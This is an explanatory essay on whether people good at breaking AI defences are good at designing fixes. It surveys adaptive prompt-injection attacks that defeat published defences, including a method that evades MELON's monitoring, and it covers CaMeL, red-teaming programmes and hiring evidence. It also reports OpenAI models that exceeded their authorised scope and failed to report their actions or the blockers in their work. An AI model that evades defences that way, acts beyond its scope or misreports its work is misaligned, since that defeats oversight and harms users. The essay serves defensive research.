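Nicholas Carlini, who broke kBouncer with Wagner, is now better known for breaking defences in machine learning. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), he says he spent a couple of summers at a security consultancy before starting a PhD under Wagner. He then worked on hardware security at Intel for a summer and moved to machine learning in 2016. When an interviewer asked whether he had published more attacks than the rest of the field combined, he replied that this was probably true for attacks on image classifier defences (The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*).

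Some people were angry with Nicholas Carlini for breaking their defences and accused him of not caring about humanity. He answered them in an essay, which he discusses in Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025). He attacks systems because he enjoys it, and he thinks he is much better at it than at anything else. His rule for choosing work is to multiply how good you are at something by how much it matters, and he believes attacks generally help the field.

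He adds that he has no evidence he'd be good at most other work. He was thinking of fields such as medicine, so he isn't admitting that he can't design defences. But his remark suggests one reason few people build a long record in both roles. Someone who follows his rule will keep doing what they're already best at, and nobody will learn how good they might have been in the other role.

Carlini's account of how he works suggests that much of his skill is recognising familiar mistakes. He compares a new defence for image classifiers with the many he has broken, and looks for the pattern it fits. His talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* includes an example from a leading security conference. The classifier was normally right 92% of the time, but the designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on a sample of pictures. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed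 one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

To do that, he needed to notice that the designers had tested their defence badly, but he didn't need to know how to build a better one. He also says that designers often justify a defence with complicated mathematics and then implement something almost entirely different, so an attacker may do better by reading the code. A designer can't ignore the justification, because there must be some reason to expect the defence to work against attacks nobody has tried yet.

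In the talk, Carlini says that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and made very limited progress. Accuracy under attack had barely improved in the previous four years. Understanding why so many defences failed was evidently not enough for him or anyone else to solve the problem. This is only weak evidence about his skill at designing fixes, since researchers who specialised in defence didn't solve it either.

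### Twelve broken defences

Carlini was also a lead author of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences for language models by attacking them. For most of these defences, the originally reported success rate for attackers was close to zero. The researchers used programs that revise an attack based on the result of the last attempt, and also ran a contest with over 500 human attackers. These are the results for seven of the defences.

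| Defence | How it works | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
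| PIGuard | Uses a second model to filter out attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Attacks on MELON, a defence against instructions hidden in outside text, show how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence. MELON runs the agent normally and records its actions, then runs it again on the same text with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise that text. If the agent repeats any action, the action probably came from hidden instructions, and MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues' attack program succeeded 76% of the time without details of this method. With the details, it wrote attacks that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

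People with long records as attackers had designed at least three of the 12 defences. Wagner co-wrote both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search program for the new attacks, also co-wrote StruQ. Andy Zou led the work on Circuit Breakers after leading the paper that introduced GCG, a widely used automated attack on language models.

All three of these defences failed at least 96% of the time, while PIGuard failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used different attacks and tests for different defences and warn that the numbers may not be comparable, so the gap doesn't show that attackers design worse defences. But the results don't support the idea that a record of successful attacks makes someone's defence likely to survive.

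Florian Tramèr has a mixed record as a designer of defences. In 2017 he led *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which proposed training image classifiers on attacks generated against other models. In 2020 he, Nicholas Carlini and others broke 13 published defences. A later paper by Milad Nasr, Tramèr and others cites his earlier work among the evidence that training on attacks prepared in advance fails when attackers adapt.

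One defence for image classifiers has lasted much better, and Aleksander Mądry and his students, who developed it, had also worked on attack. Carlini says they simplified one of his attack methods. Their defence runs an attack throughout training, searching for small changes to pictures that fool the current classifier and then teaching it to label the changed pictures correctly. Nasr and colleagues write that only this kind of training has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in the training.

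Carlini puts the accuracy of such classifiers under attack at about 50–70%. Even at 70%, an attacker with four independent attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time. Mądry's defence is good evidence that knowledge of attacks can help a designer. But both it and TSAIL's contest entry depend on generating attacks automatically, which is harder to do against language models. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time.

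### CaMeL, a defence by some of the same people

Carlini and Tramèr also helped design CaMeL (2025), a defence against prompt injection. Its lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, had helped run the contest to extract secrets from language models, and five of the ten authors later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. Two months before CaMeL appeared, Carlini predicted in the Metacast interview that models would stay vulnerable to fairly simple attacks for a long time. He thought people would have to build systems that remain secure when the model makes a mistake.

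CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text, but can't use tools and only returns information. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

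In the Comet case, the first model would have written a program to open the web page, pass it to the second model and display the summary. The instructions hidden in the Reddit comment might have distorted the summary, but they couldn't have added a step to open the user's Gmail account.

An attacker might still interfere with the data used in a legitimate step. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to an address in a colleague's message, but an attacker has replaced that address with their own. The program would follow the same steps, but the report would go to the attacker. Because CaMeL records that the address came from the message, a rule can block the email or ask the user to confirm it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that only restricting which tools an agent may use is less effective, because if the agent may send email, an attacker can make it leak data in a plausible-looking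 email.

These restrictions make the agent less useful. Its designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The design is awkward for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", since the model that plans the steps can't read the email. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the rules require confirmation too often, users may start approving everything.

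*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which examines attacks that spread from one agent to another, reports that CaMeL has been much more secure on AgentDojo than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or limiting the agent's tools, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. This is encouraging, but adaptive attacks get past both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95% of the time, so outperforming those two is not a demanding test. Nasr and colleagues, who include five of CaMeL's designers, did not include CaMeL among the 12 defences they attacked.

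*Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies a possible weakness in the software that runs the program. CaMeL uses a restricted version of Python, and some Python features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. For example, a program may stop early when an error occurs, and whether it stopped can reveal something about private data. The paper recommends writing the steps in a simpler language designed for security.

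CaMeL is the clearest case here of well-known attackers producing a defence that holds up better than earlier ones. Their experience may have helped mainly by convincing them to stop relying on the model to resist attacks. The design draws largely on existing ideas. It separates commands from data and tracks where data came from, which are both old ideas in software security, and it uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text, following the earlier Dual LLM pattern.

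### Counting the people who failed

Researchers could test whether defences designed by attackers last longer than others. They would collect every defence published at a few conferences over several years, including obscure ones, and note which designers had already published a successful attack. New attackers would then spend equal time on each defence, and the researchers would check that the defended system remained useful.

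Comparing how long defences survived after publication would be easier but misleading, because a famous attacker's defence is a more attractive target and might fall sooner even if it were stronger. Recording only whether a defence was eventually broken wouldn't distinguish between designers either, since nearly all defences are broken. The 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested all failed, so any difference between designers would have to be measured by how much effort an attack took or how often it worked.

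A large number of moves from offensive to defensive jobs would be evidence that employers were willing to hire attackers as defenders, but not that the attackers did the new job well. To judge that, records would have to include people who applied and were rejected, and separate those who left defensive work because they struggled from those who, like Carlini, preferred attacking.

The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment, developed at the University of Maryland, groups cybersecurity jobs partly by whether a person starts an action or responds to someone else's. This describes the work reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that different people are good at each kind of job. To test whether they are, an employer would have to try the same recruits in both kinds, including those whose scores suggested they were suited to only one.

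## How AI red-team programmes turn findings into fixes

When AI companies describe how they repaired a model, they usually say that one group attacked it, another changed it, and somebody attacked it again. The attackers' part in the repair ranges from none to supplying some of the training data.

### Who does what at four companies

Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than 80 operations by the company's AI red team. It recommends break-fix cycles, in which the red team attacks a system, developers change it, and the red team attacks again, until a wide range of attacks fail. More than one round is needed, partly because a mitigation can introduce new risks.

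Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models. According to their 2024 technical report, an independent red team inside the company repeatedly examined one of the models while its developers were still training it to behave safely. The developers used the red team's feedback to decide what training data to add, and harmful responses became much less common.

OpenAI's outside experts contributed more directly to fixing GPT-4. The 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report says that the company engaged over 50 of them and used their recommendations and training data in its mitigations. For example, OpenAI collected extra data to make the model better at refusing requests for help making dangerous chemicals.

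Anthropic researchers designed filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, then invited outsiders to break them (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In the first test, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But this version refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers had to design a less restrictive one. When Anthropic later opened a version to the public, four people got through all eight levels of the test.

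Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers both attacks and fixes. Google DeepMind researchers built programs that attack the Gemini models automatically, trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of the attacks, and tested it against attacks adapted to the new defence.

| Case | Who found failures | Who designed the fix | Who tested it again |
|---|---|---|---|
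| Microsoft, Phi-3 | An independent red team in the company | The model's developers, using the red team's feedback | The red team |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | OpenAI and over 50 outside experts | OpenAI, using the experts' advice and data | OpenAI, with experts trying versions still in development |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic's researchers and outside attackers | Anthropic's researchers | Members of the public |
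| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 | Researchers and their attack programs | Google DeepMind's researchers | Researchers and their attack programs |

The people who found the failures stayed involved at Microsoft and OpenAI, but the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of projects they chose to publish, which may not be typical. The accounts also don't include ratings of individual red-teamers' suggestions, so we can't tell whether the best attackers gave OpenAI the best advice, or whether a good fix came mainly from the people who trained the model.

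### A model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a more recent case. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), researchers raised concerns during internal testing, about a month before the model's expected release. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported the actions it had taken.

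OpenAI decided not to release the model. Withholding a model prevents harm to customers but leaves them without the model, so it doesn't meet the standard for a good fix. Proposing it also takes little skill at designing fixes, since a researcher who didn't know how to make the model report its actions could still see that OpenAI shouldn't release it.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, though they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced these omissions.

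There is a record of the finding, mitigation and retest for the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the mitigation is a set of instructions in Codex, so it presumably doesn't help someone who uses the model in other software.

There appears to be no public record of who designed the changes, or of whether the researchers who had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra took part. It's also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the model OpenAI withheld or a separately trained one. The case shows that a test result can stop a release, but it isn't evidence of how well the people who ran the tests can design fixes.

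### What researchers know about red-teamers

Interviews and surveys cover how red-teamers work in more detail than what happens to their advice. Ren and colleagues' interviews in China, for example, don't record how often the red-teamers' fixes worked.

Red-teamers' training may limit the fixes they can design. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Someone with little legal knowledge might easily get a chatbot to give harmful legal advice, but judge poorly which legal questions it should still answer.

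How a company organises the work also affects how much red-teamers can contribute. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers and attendees at live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it was easy to get harmful answers that way. Experts usually had fewer time restrictions, and in two of the six exercises red teaming continued for six or seven months before release. Someone with 40 minutes to break a model has almost no time to diagnose the cause, so failing to propose a fix is weak evidence that they couldn't have designed one.

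In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. This result doesn't establish what the laboratories should do with the red teams' findings. Nobody seems to have published the share of red-teamers' proposed fixes that companies adopt, or how many of the adopted fixes last.

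### Lists of flaws without repairs

Critics argue that companies use red teaming to look responsible without showing that they have fixed anything. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, all of which found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. When the model was publicly available, companies often did not specify their mitigations, and no standards existed for reporting whether a mitigation had helped. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

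This evidence comes from what companies had made public, so they may have made some of the missing repairs privately. The exercises also date from 2023 or earlier. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can now stop a release, although the tests were reported as safety evaluations and nothing in the reports attributes the decision to a red team.

A published list of mitigations can mix finished work with ideas. In an exercise on DeepMind's Gopher model, the suggestions ranged from training the model together with an attacking model to a conceptual proposal for training it to avoid harmful outputs. Counting the suggestions would give both the same credit, even though someone still had to test the conceptual one.

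Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" when an organisation has no process for turning findings into improvements. They also object to red teaming that starts after developers have built the system. At the planning stage, a red team can ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how an adversary might exploit the proposed system, and what it must never do. Threat modellers do much of this work, and their advice can take little work to carry out because there is less to rebuild. But there is no finished system to attack yet, so it is harder to tell whether the advice is good.

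One reply to the critics is that red-teamers are useful because they are independent of the system's builders. An engineer who will have to repair every failure has a reason to overlook the ones that would take the most work to fix. Feffer and colleagues accept a version of this argument, warning that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicts of interest. External teams may be more willing to recommend it but often lack the power to make it happen.

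Majumdar and colleagues add that an organisation doesn't have to address every risk a red team identifies. It may reasonably accept a minor risk, and it still benefits from knowing about it before deployment. On this view, a red team has done its job if it hands over an accurate list of risks.

Independence is a good reason for red-teamers not to judge their own fixes, but it doesn't justify a company leaving serious failures unrepaired, because the company can assign the repairs to someone else. Red-teamers can also suggest a fix without being responsible for it, as OpenAI's outside experts did.

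Some failures persist because nobody knows how to fix them. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), programmers can often repair ordinary software flaws with a small code change, but there is still no reliable fix for the altered pictures that fool image classifiers. Developers of open-source models also can't mitigate a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded.

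Sinha and colleagues recommend designs that don't depend on the model being perfectly secure, which is also the idea behind CaMeL. They suggest several layers of protection, and reports that group specific attacks under the unfixable weakness they exploit. Such reports would help a company record that it had blocked one attack without claiming to have removed the underlying weakness.

The share of a red-teamer's findings that get fixed is a poor measure of skill. Suppose one red-teamer reports ten missing permission checks and developers fix nine, while another reports two ways to plant instructions in a web page and developers fix neither. The second person may have found the more important failures, and the repair counts don't show which of them would design better fixes.

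### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use AI to find them. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own code for flaws. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

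Anthropic (2026) gives counts, as of November 2, for each step from discovery to repair. They cover ordinary open-source software, not AI systems.

| Stage | Number | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Six security research firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms and Anthropic |
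| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, skipping the outside review stage. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The other 1,862 went through the outside firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a figure of about 0.6% because it compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidate flaws. Most of those candidates had not been reported to a maintainer, so the lower figure mainly reflects a delay in checking and reporting.

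The number of fixes is also in dispute. VulnCheck's 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the 629 comes from the summary on Anthropic's dashboard. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar mismatch, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Between the two comparisons, the ledger total rose by 15 and the dashboard total by 208, so patching appears to have nearly stopped according to the ledger but not according to the dashboard.

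Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, so the ledger may not yet show the more recent patches. Schneier (2026) had also said in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that something about the data seemed wrong, and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more detail.

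Some of the unpatched reports probably don't need a patch. Anthropic's figures imply that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. A real flaw can lie in code that an attacker can't normally reach. In November Anthropic also lowered its count of reported flaws after finding that many duplicated its other findings.

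Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had a much worse experience than the 94.2% suggests. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg received 45 reports and examined 34. He concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. One project can't give the error rate for all 680, but it shows how much checking can fall to the person who is also supposed to write the patches.

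Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. Of the findings that both had rated in September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and maintainers put 51.3% there, according to Garrity. A maintainer who leaves a minor flaw until next month may be prioritising sensibly.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and notes that users may not have installed it. This is the last stage it publishes, so there is no count of fixes that survived a new attack. In the experiments on human and AI patches, reviewers rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed testing, so some of the 629 fixes may be incomplete or may have broken something else.

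### Why a backlog says little about skill

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), identifies the bottleneck as people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the number was also low because many reports were recent and because it was probably missing patches that maintainers had released without an announcement.

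A backlog can grow without any change in skill. Suppose ten engineers each complete two sound fixes a week and receive 15 reports a week between them, so they have no backlog. Then a new AI model raises the number of reports to 150 a week. After ten weeks, the engineers have received 1,500 reports and completed 200 fixes, or 13%. If they had worked twice as fast without losing quality, they would still have fixed only 27%.

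The backlog would be the same whether these engineers were all excellent finders, all poor finders or a mix. It depends partly on their skill at fixing, which affects how quickly they work and how many patches fail, but also on how many reports arrive, how many engineers there are and what else they have to do. In Glasswing's open-source work, the finder is an AI model and the fixers are mostly people, so comparing its discoveries with their patches can't show whether people who are good at one task are good at the other.

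Companies that repaired their own code made faster progress. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, a separate product that searches code and suggests patches, repaired over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says these businesses progressed faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process.

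The comparison isn't controlled, because the flaws and software differed and one group used a different model. But it fits the idea that time, access and authority matter a great deal. A volunteer may know exactly how to repair a flaw but have little time to do it.

Well-funded companies can have this problem too. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a May meeting at Microsoft where a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up with the model. In April alone, it had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, the company's software for sharing documents. Microsoft employs many people who can design fixes, but it had not planned for that many discoveries at once.

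Some of the effort has since moved from finding flaws to the later steps. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it will gradually shift its support towards reporting, fixing and deploying, and that many partners already use the model to write patches. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, so that maintainers don't have to sort through the rest.

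A finder's organisation can also pay someone else to write the fix. In an earlier project, Claude found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic brought in outside security professionals to confirm the findings and write patches, according to VentureBeat. A patch helps maintainers more than a report does, but they still have to decide whether to accept it. If AI models write most of the patches, the main shortage may become people who can tell whether a fix is right, rather than people who can write one.

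## Hiring, organising teams and weighing advice

A company that asks its best red-teamer to design a fix is counting on that person to be good at both finding failures and fixing them. The stronger the correlation between the two skills, the more likely that is.

### From a correlation to one person

Suppose both skills follow a bell curve, and fixing skill rises in a straight line with finding skill. Someone better at finding failures than 99% of people is about 2.33 standard deviations above average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). Their estimated fixing skill is 2.33 times r, the correlation between the two skills. If r is 0.3, that is 0.70 standard deviations above average, or about the 76th percentile. If r is 0.6, it is 1.40, or about the 92nd.

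Individuals vary widely around these estimates. If fixing skill has a standard deviation of 1 across all people, its standard deviation among people with the same finding skill is √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 if r is 0.3 and 0.80 if r is 0.6. So if r is 0.3, knowing that someone is excellent at finding failure modes reduces the uncertainty about their fixing skill by only about 5%.

| Someone at the 99th percentile for finding | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
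|---|---|---|---|
| Expected percentile for fixing | 50th | 76th | 92nd |
| Range covering the middle 80% of such people | 10th–90th | 30th–97th | 64th–99th |
| Chance of being below average at fixing | 50% | 23% | 4% |
| Chance of being in the top 10% at fixing | 10% | 27% | 56% |

These values of r are only illustrations, and the percentiles assume an unselected group, such as all the engineers who might apply for a job. Among people already hired for their skill at finding failures, that skill varies less, which lowers r (range restriction). The best finder on a red team will therefore stand out less from colleagues in designing fixes.

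### Records and work samples

Psychologists judge a hiring method by how closely applicants' scores correlate with their later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that these correlations are considerably lower than the field had believed, though the methods remain useful. The updated estimates below are from their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

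| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the actual job. The values behind the averages vary a lot between workplaces. The middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from 0.21 to about 0.45 for work samples.

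Experience alone is a very poor guide when hiring. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and later performance, across 44 samples with 11,785 workers. They caution employers against selecting people by the usual measures of experience.

A record of discoveries is better evidence than years served, because it shows what someone achieved. But for a job designing fixes, it is evidence about a different task. If the record has a reliability of 0.5, it correlates at about 0.7 with finding skill. Multiplying by the correlation between finding and fixing gives 0.21 if that is 0.3, and 0.42 if it is 0.6. A record of discoveries could therefore be worse than an average work sample or better, depending on a number nobody knows. (The comparison is rough,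 since the 0.33 is for overall job performance, of which fixing skill is only a part.)

A work sample in which candidates fix AI failures tests the skill the job needs. Sackett and colleagues found that job-specific methods tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. But *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) distinguishes a testing method from the quality it measures, so the content of a work sample matters more than its label. If candidates spend it attacking a chatbot, the employer learns about their skill at finding failures, not fixing them.

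Some psychologists dispute the newer estimates. About 80% of the underlying studies tested current employees, and earlier researchers had corrected their results for range restriction using figures from studies of applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that this correction was usually far too large, and they made none where they had no good basis for one. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that range restriction can also matter among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think it implausible that selection in the average study was extreme enough to have a large effect. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they endorse the correction when researchers have the information to make it.

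Researchers still disagree, mostly about mental ability tests. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports their use. The dispute matters less here, because work samples predict job performance far better than years of experience on both the old and the new estimates.

### What AI safety teams look for

Hiring managers in AI safety already prefer to see candidates work before hiring them. MATS, which runs a training programme for new AI safety researchers, reports on 23 interviews from late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. The strongest signal in a candidate's favour was having worked directly with the employer or someone whose judgement the employer trusted. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they could not risk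 mistakes.

The interviewees described safety research and putting safety measures into products as distinct roles at the leading AI companies. The second role requires something very close to fixing skill, because the person has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The companies fill these jobs largely from their own engineering staff, who know the systems, and MATS reports that outsiders cannot study this work. An outside red-teamer may therefore have had no chance to build a record of fixes, and an employer who demanded one would reject some good fixers.

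The interviews don't show how many teams are short of finders or how many are short of fixers. An earlier MATS report sorted researchers into Iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda, Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who support other people's research. These categories don't separate finders from fixers, since a skilled red-teamer and a skilled designer of defences could both be Iterators. Another review of hiring needs, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, finds a shortage of senior researchers and says the field might also need more people in AI security.

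Some organisations wanted four-week work trials purely to assess candidates, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. Others said even three-month projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Both may be right, since a month is long enough to build and test several fixes but probably too short to judge whether someone can set their own direction.

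### A fair test of fixing

A fair test would give every candidate the same known failure to fix, along with a full report of its cause, a working attack and access to the system. New attackers would then test each fix, and separate checks would measure how it affected ordinary use.

Amazon ran a contest with this kind of scoring in 2025. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how five university teams built automated attackers while another five each made a coding assistant safer. Each attacker held 200 conversations with each assistant, trying to get insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The organisers hid each team's identity from the others. To catch assistants that refused too much, the organisers also tested them on harmless requests, some disguised with the attackers' tricks.

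In the first tournament, an assistant's final score was the percentage of conversations it defended, multiplied by the fourth power of the share of its original usefulness that it kept.

| Rank | Conversations defended | Usefulness kept | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 100% | 90.1 |
| 2 | 75.1% | 91.9% | 53.6 |
| 3 | 50.3% | 100% | 50.3 |
| 4 | 87.1% | 74.7% | 27.1 |
| 5 | 41.4% | 82.6% | 19.2 |

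The team in fourth place had the second-best defence, but its assistant had lost a quarter of its usefulness. It finished below a team that lost about half its conversations but kept its assistant fully useful. Without the fourth power in the scoring formula, the fourth-placed team would have scored 65 and come third. An employer also has to decide how much lost usefulness matters, and should do so before seeing any candidate's fix.

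Starting with the second tournament, Sahai and colleagues also gave attackers 200 unscored conversations with each assistant beforehand to look for weaknesses. A hiring test should give its attackers a similar chance. According to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*, attacking teams in the contest's second year also had to build simulated users, and part of their score depended on how useful the resulting applications were.

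One repair is too small a sample of someone's skill, just as one patient is too small a sample of a doctor's. Four short repairs of different kinds would be better than one long one, and a mixed panel should probably score them. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1987 review which found that ratings of job candidates predicted performance better when psychologists and managers judged together than when either group judged alone.

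Candidates should be allowed to use AI tools in the hiring test, since they will use them at work. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. Employers could therefore include a patch that passes its tests but is wrong, and ask candidates whether they would release it.

### Four ways to organise the work

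A company can keep finders and fixers in separate teams, mix them in one team, rotate people between the roles, or pair a finder with a fixer for each repair. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements directly.

Separate teams keep the red team independent of the fixes it tests and let the company hire the best person for each job. But knowledge gets lost in the handover, and a red team that never sees what happens to its reports won't learn which ones were useful.

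Teams that mix attackers and defenders lose less information in the handover and can attack a fix while it is still easy to change. At least four of the five defending teams in Amazon's contest built their own attacks. One of them, PurpCorn-Plan, which won according to the University of California, Santa Barbara, also brought in outside red teams. This is weak evidence for mixing, because most of the losing teams also built their own attacks. But it suggests that people who design defences under pressure find it worthwhile to do some attacking themselves.

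Rotation makes sense if practice at finding improves fixing, but there is little evidence on whether it does. A rotated engineer would at least learn how the other team works and what its reports leave out. But if the correlation between the two skills is 0.3, a company that moves someone at the 99th percentile for finding into a fixing job loses a top finder and gets a fixer who will probably be around the 76th percentile.

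Promotion can go wrong in the same way. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied sales workers at 131 firms and found evidence that firms promote people for doing well in their current job even when other information better predicts how well they would manage. Selling and managing differ more than finding failures and fixing them, but a company that makes its best red-teamer head of mitigations takes a similar risk.

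Pairing a strong finder with a strong fixer avoids the search for one person with both skills. Out of 1,000 people, 100 are in the top tenth for finding and 100 are in the top tenth for fixing. Only about 22 people are in both groups if the correlation between the two skills is 0.3, and about 39 if it is 0.6. An employer who hires a pair can choose from all 100 finders and all 100 fixers.

A pair needs two salaries, though, and its members have to understand each other. The finder may also become attached to the fix. The arrangement that best fits the evidence is to pair a finder with a builder while they design the repair, then give the result to attackers who had no part in it. This would waste time on a small flaw with an obvious one-line repair, which the engineer who owns the code should just fix.

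### "This fails", "your fix will fail" and "my fix will work"

When a finder advises that something fails, their record of discoveries is good evidence for the claim, because the record consists of earlier claims of that kind that turned out to be true. A colleague can also ask for a demonstration, and if the attack works, the finder's reputation no longer matters.

When someone who finds failure modes says a fix will fail, they are making a prediction and may not have an attack to demonstrate yet. Their record still counts for a good deal if they have broken similar fixes, since one successful attack would prove the prediction right. But most new defences against determined attackers fail, so someone who condemns every fix will usually be right without any skill. If 90 out of 100 fixes fail within a year, an adviser who predicted that all of them would fail will have been right 90 times.

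| | Adviser who condemns everything | Adviser who discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes condemned | 100, of which 90 fail | 85, of which 83 fail |
| Fixes approved | 0 | 15, of which 7 fail |
| Correct judgements | 90 | 91 |

The two are almost equally accurate, but only one helps a company choose a fix. A company that follows the discriminating adviser's approvals cuts its failure rate from 90% to 47%. It therefore helps to ask which fixes a finder has expected to hold, and whether they did. The finder should also say how the fix will fail and to what kind of attacker, because a defence that only a well-funded government could break may be good enough for a shopping assistant.

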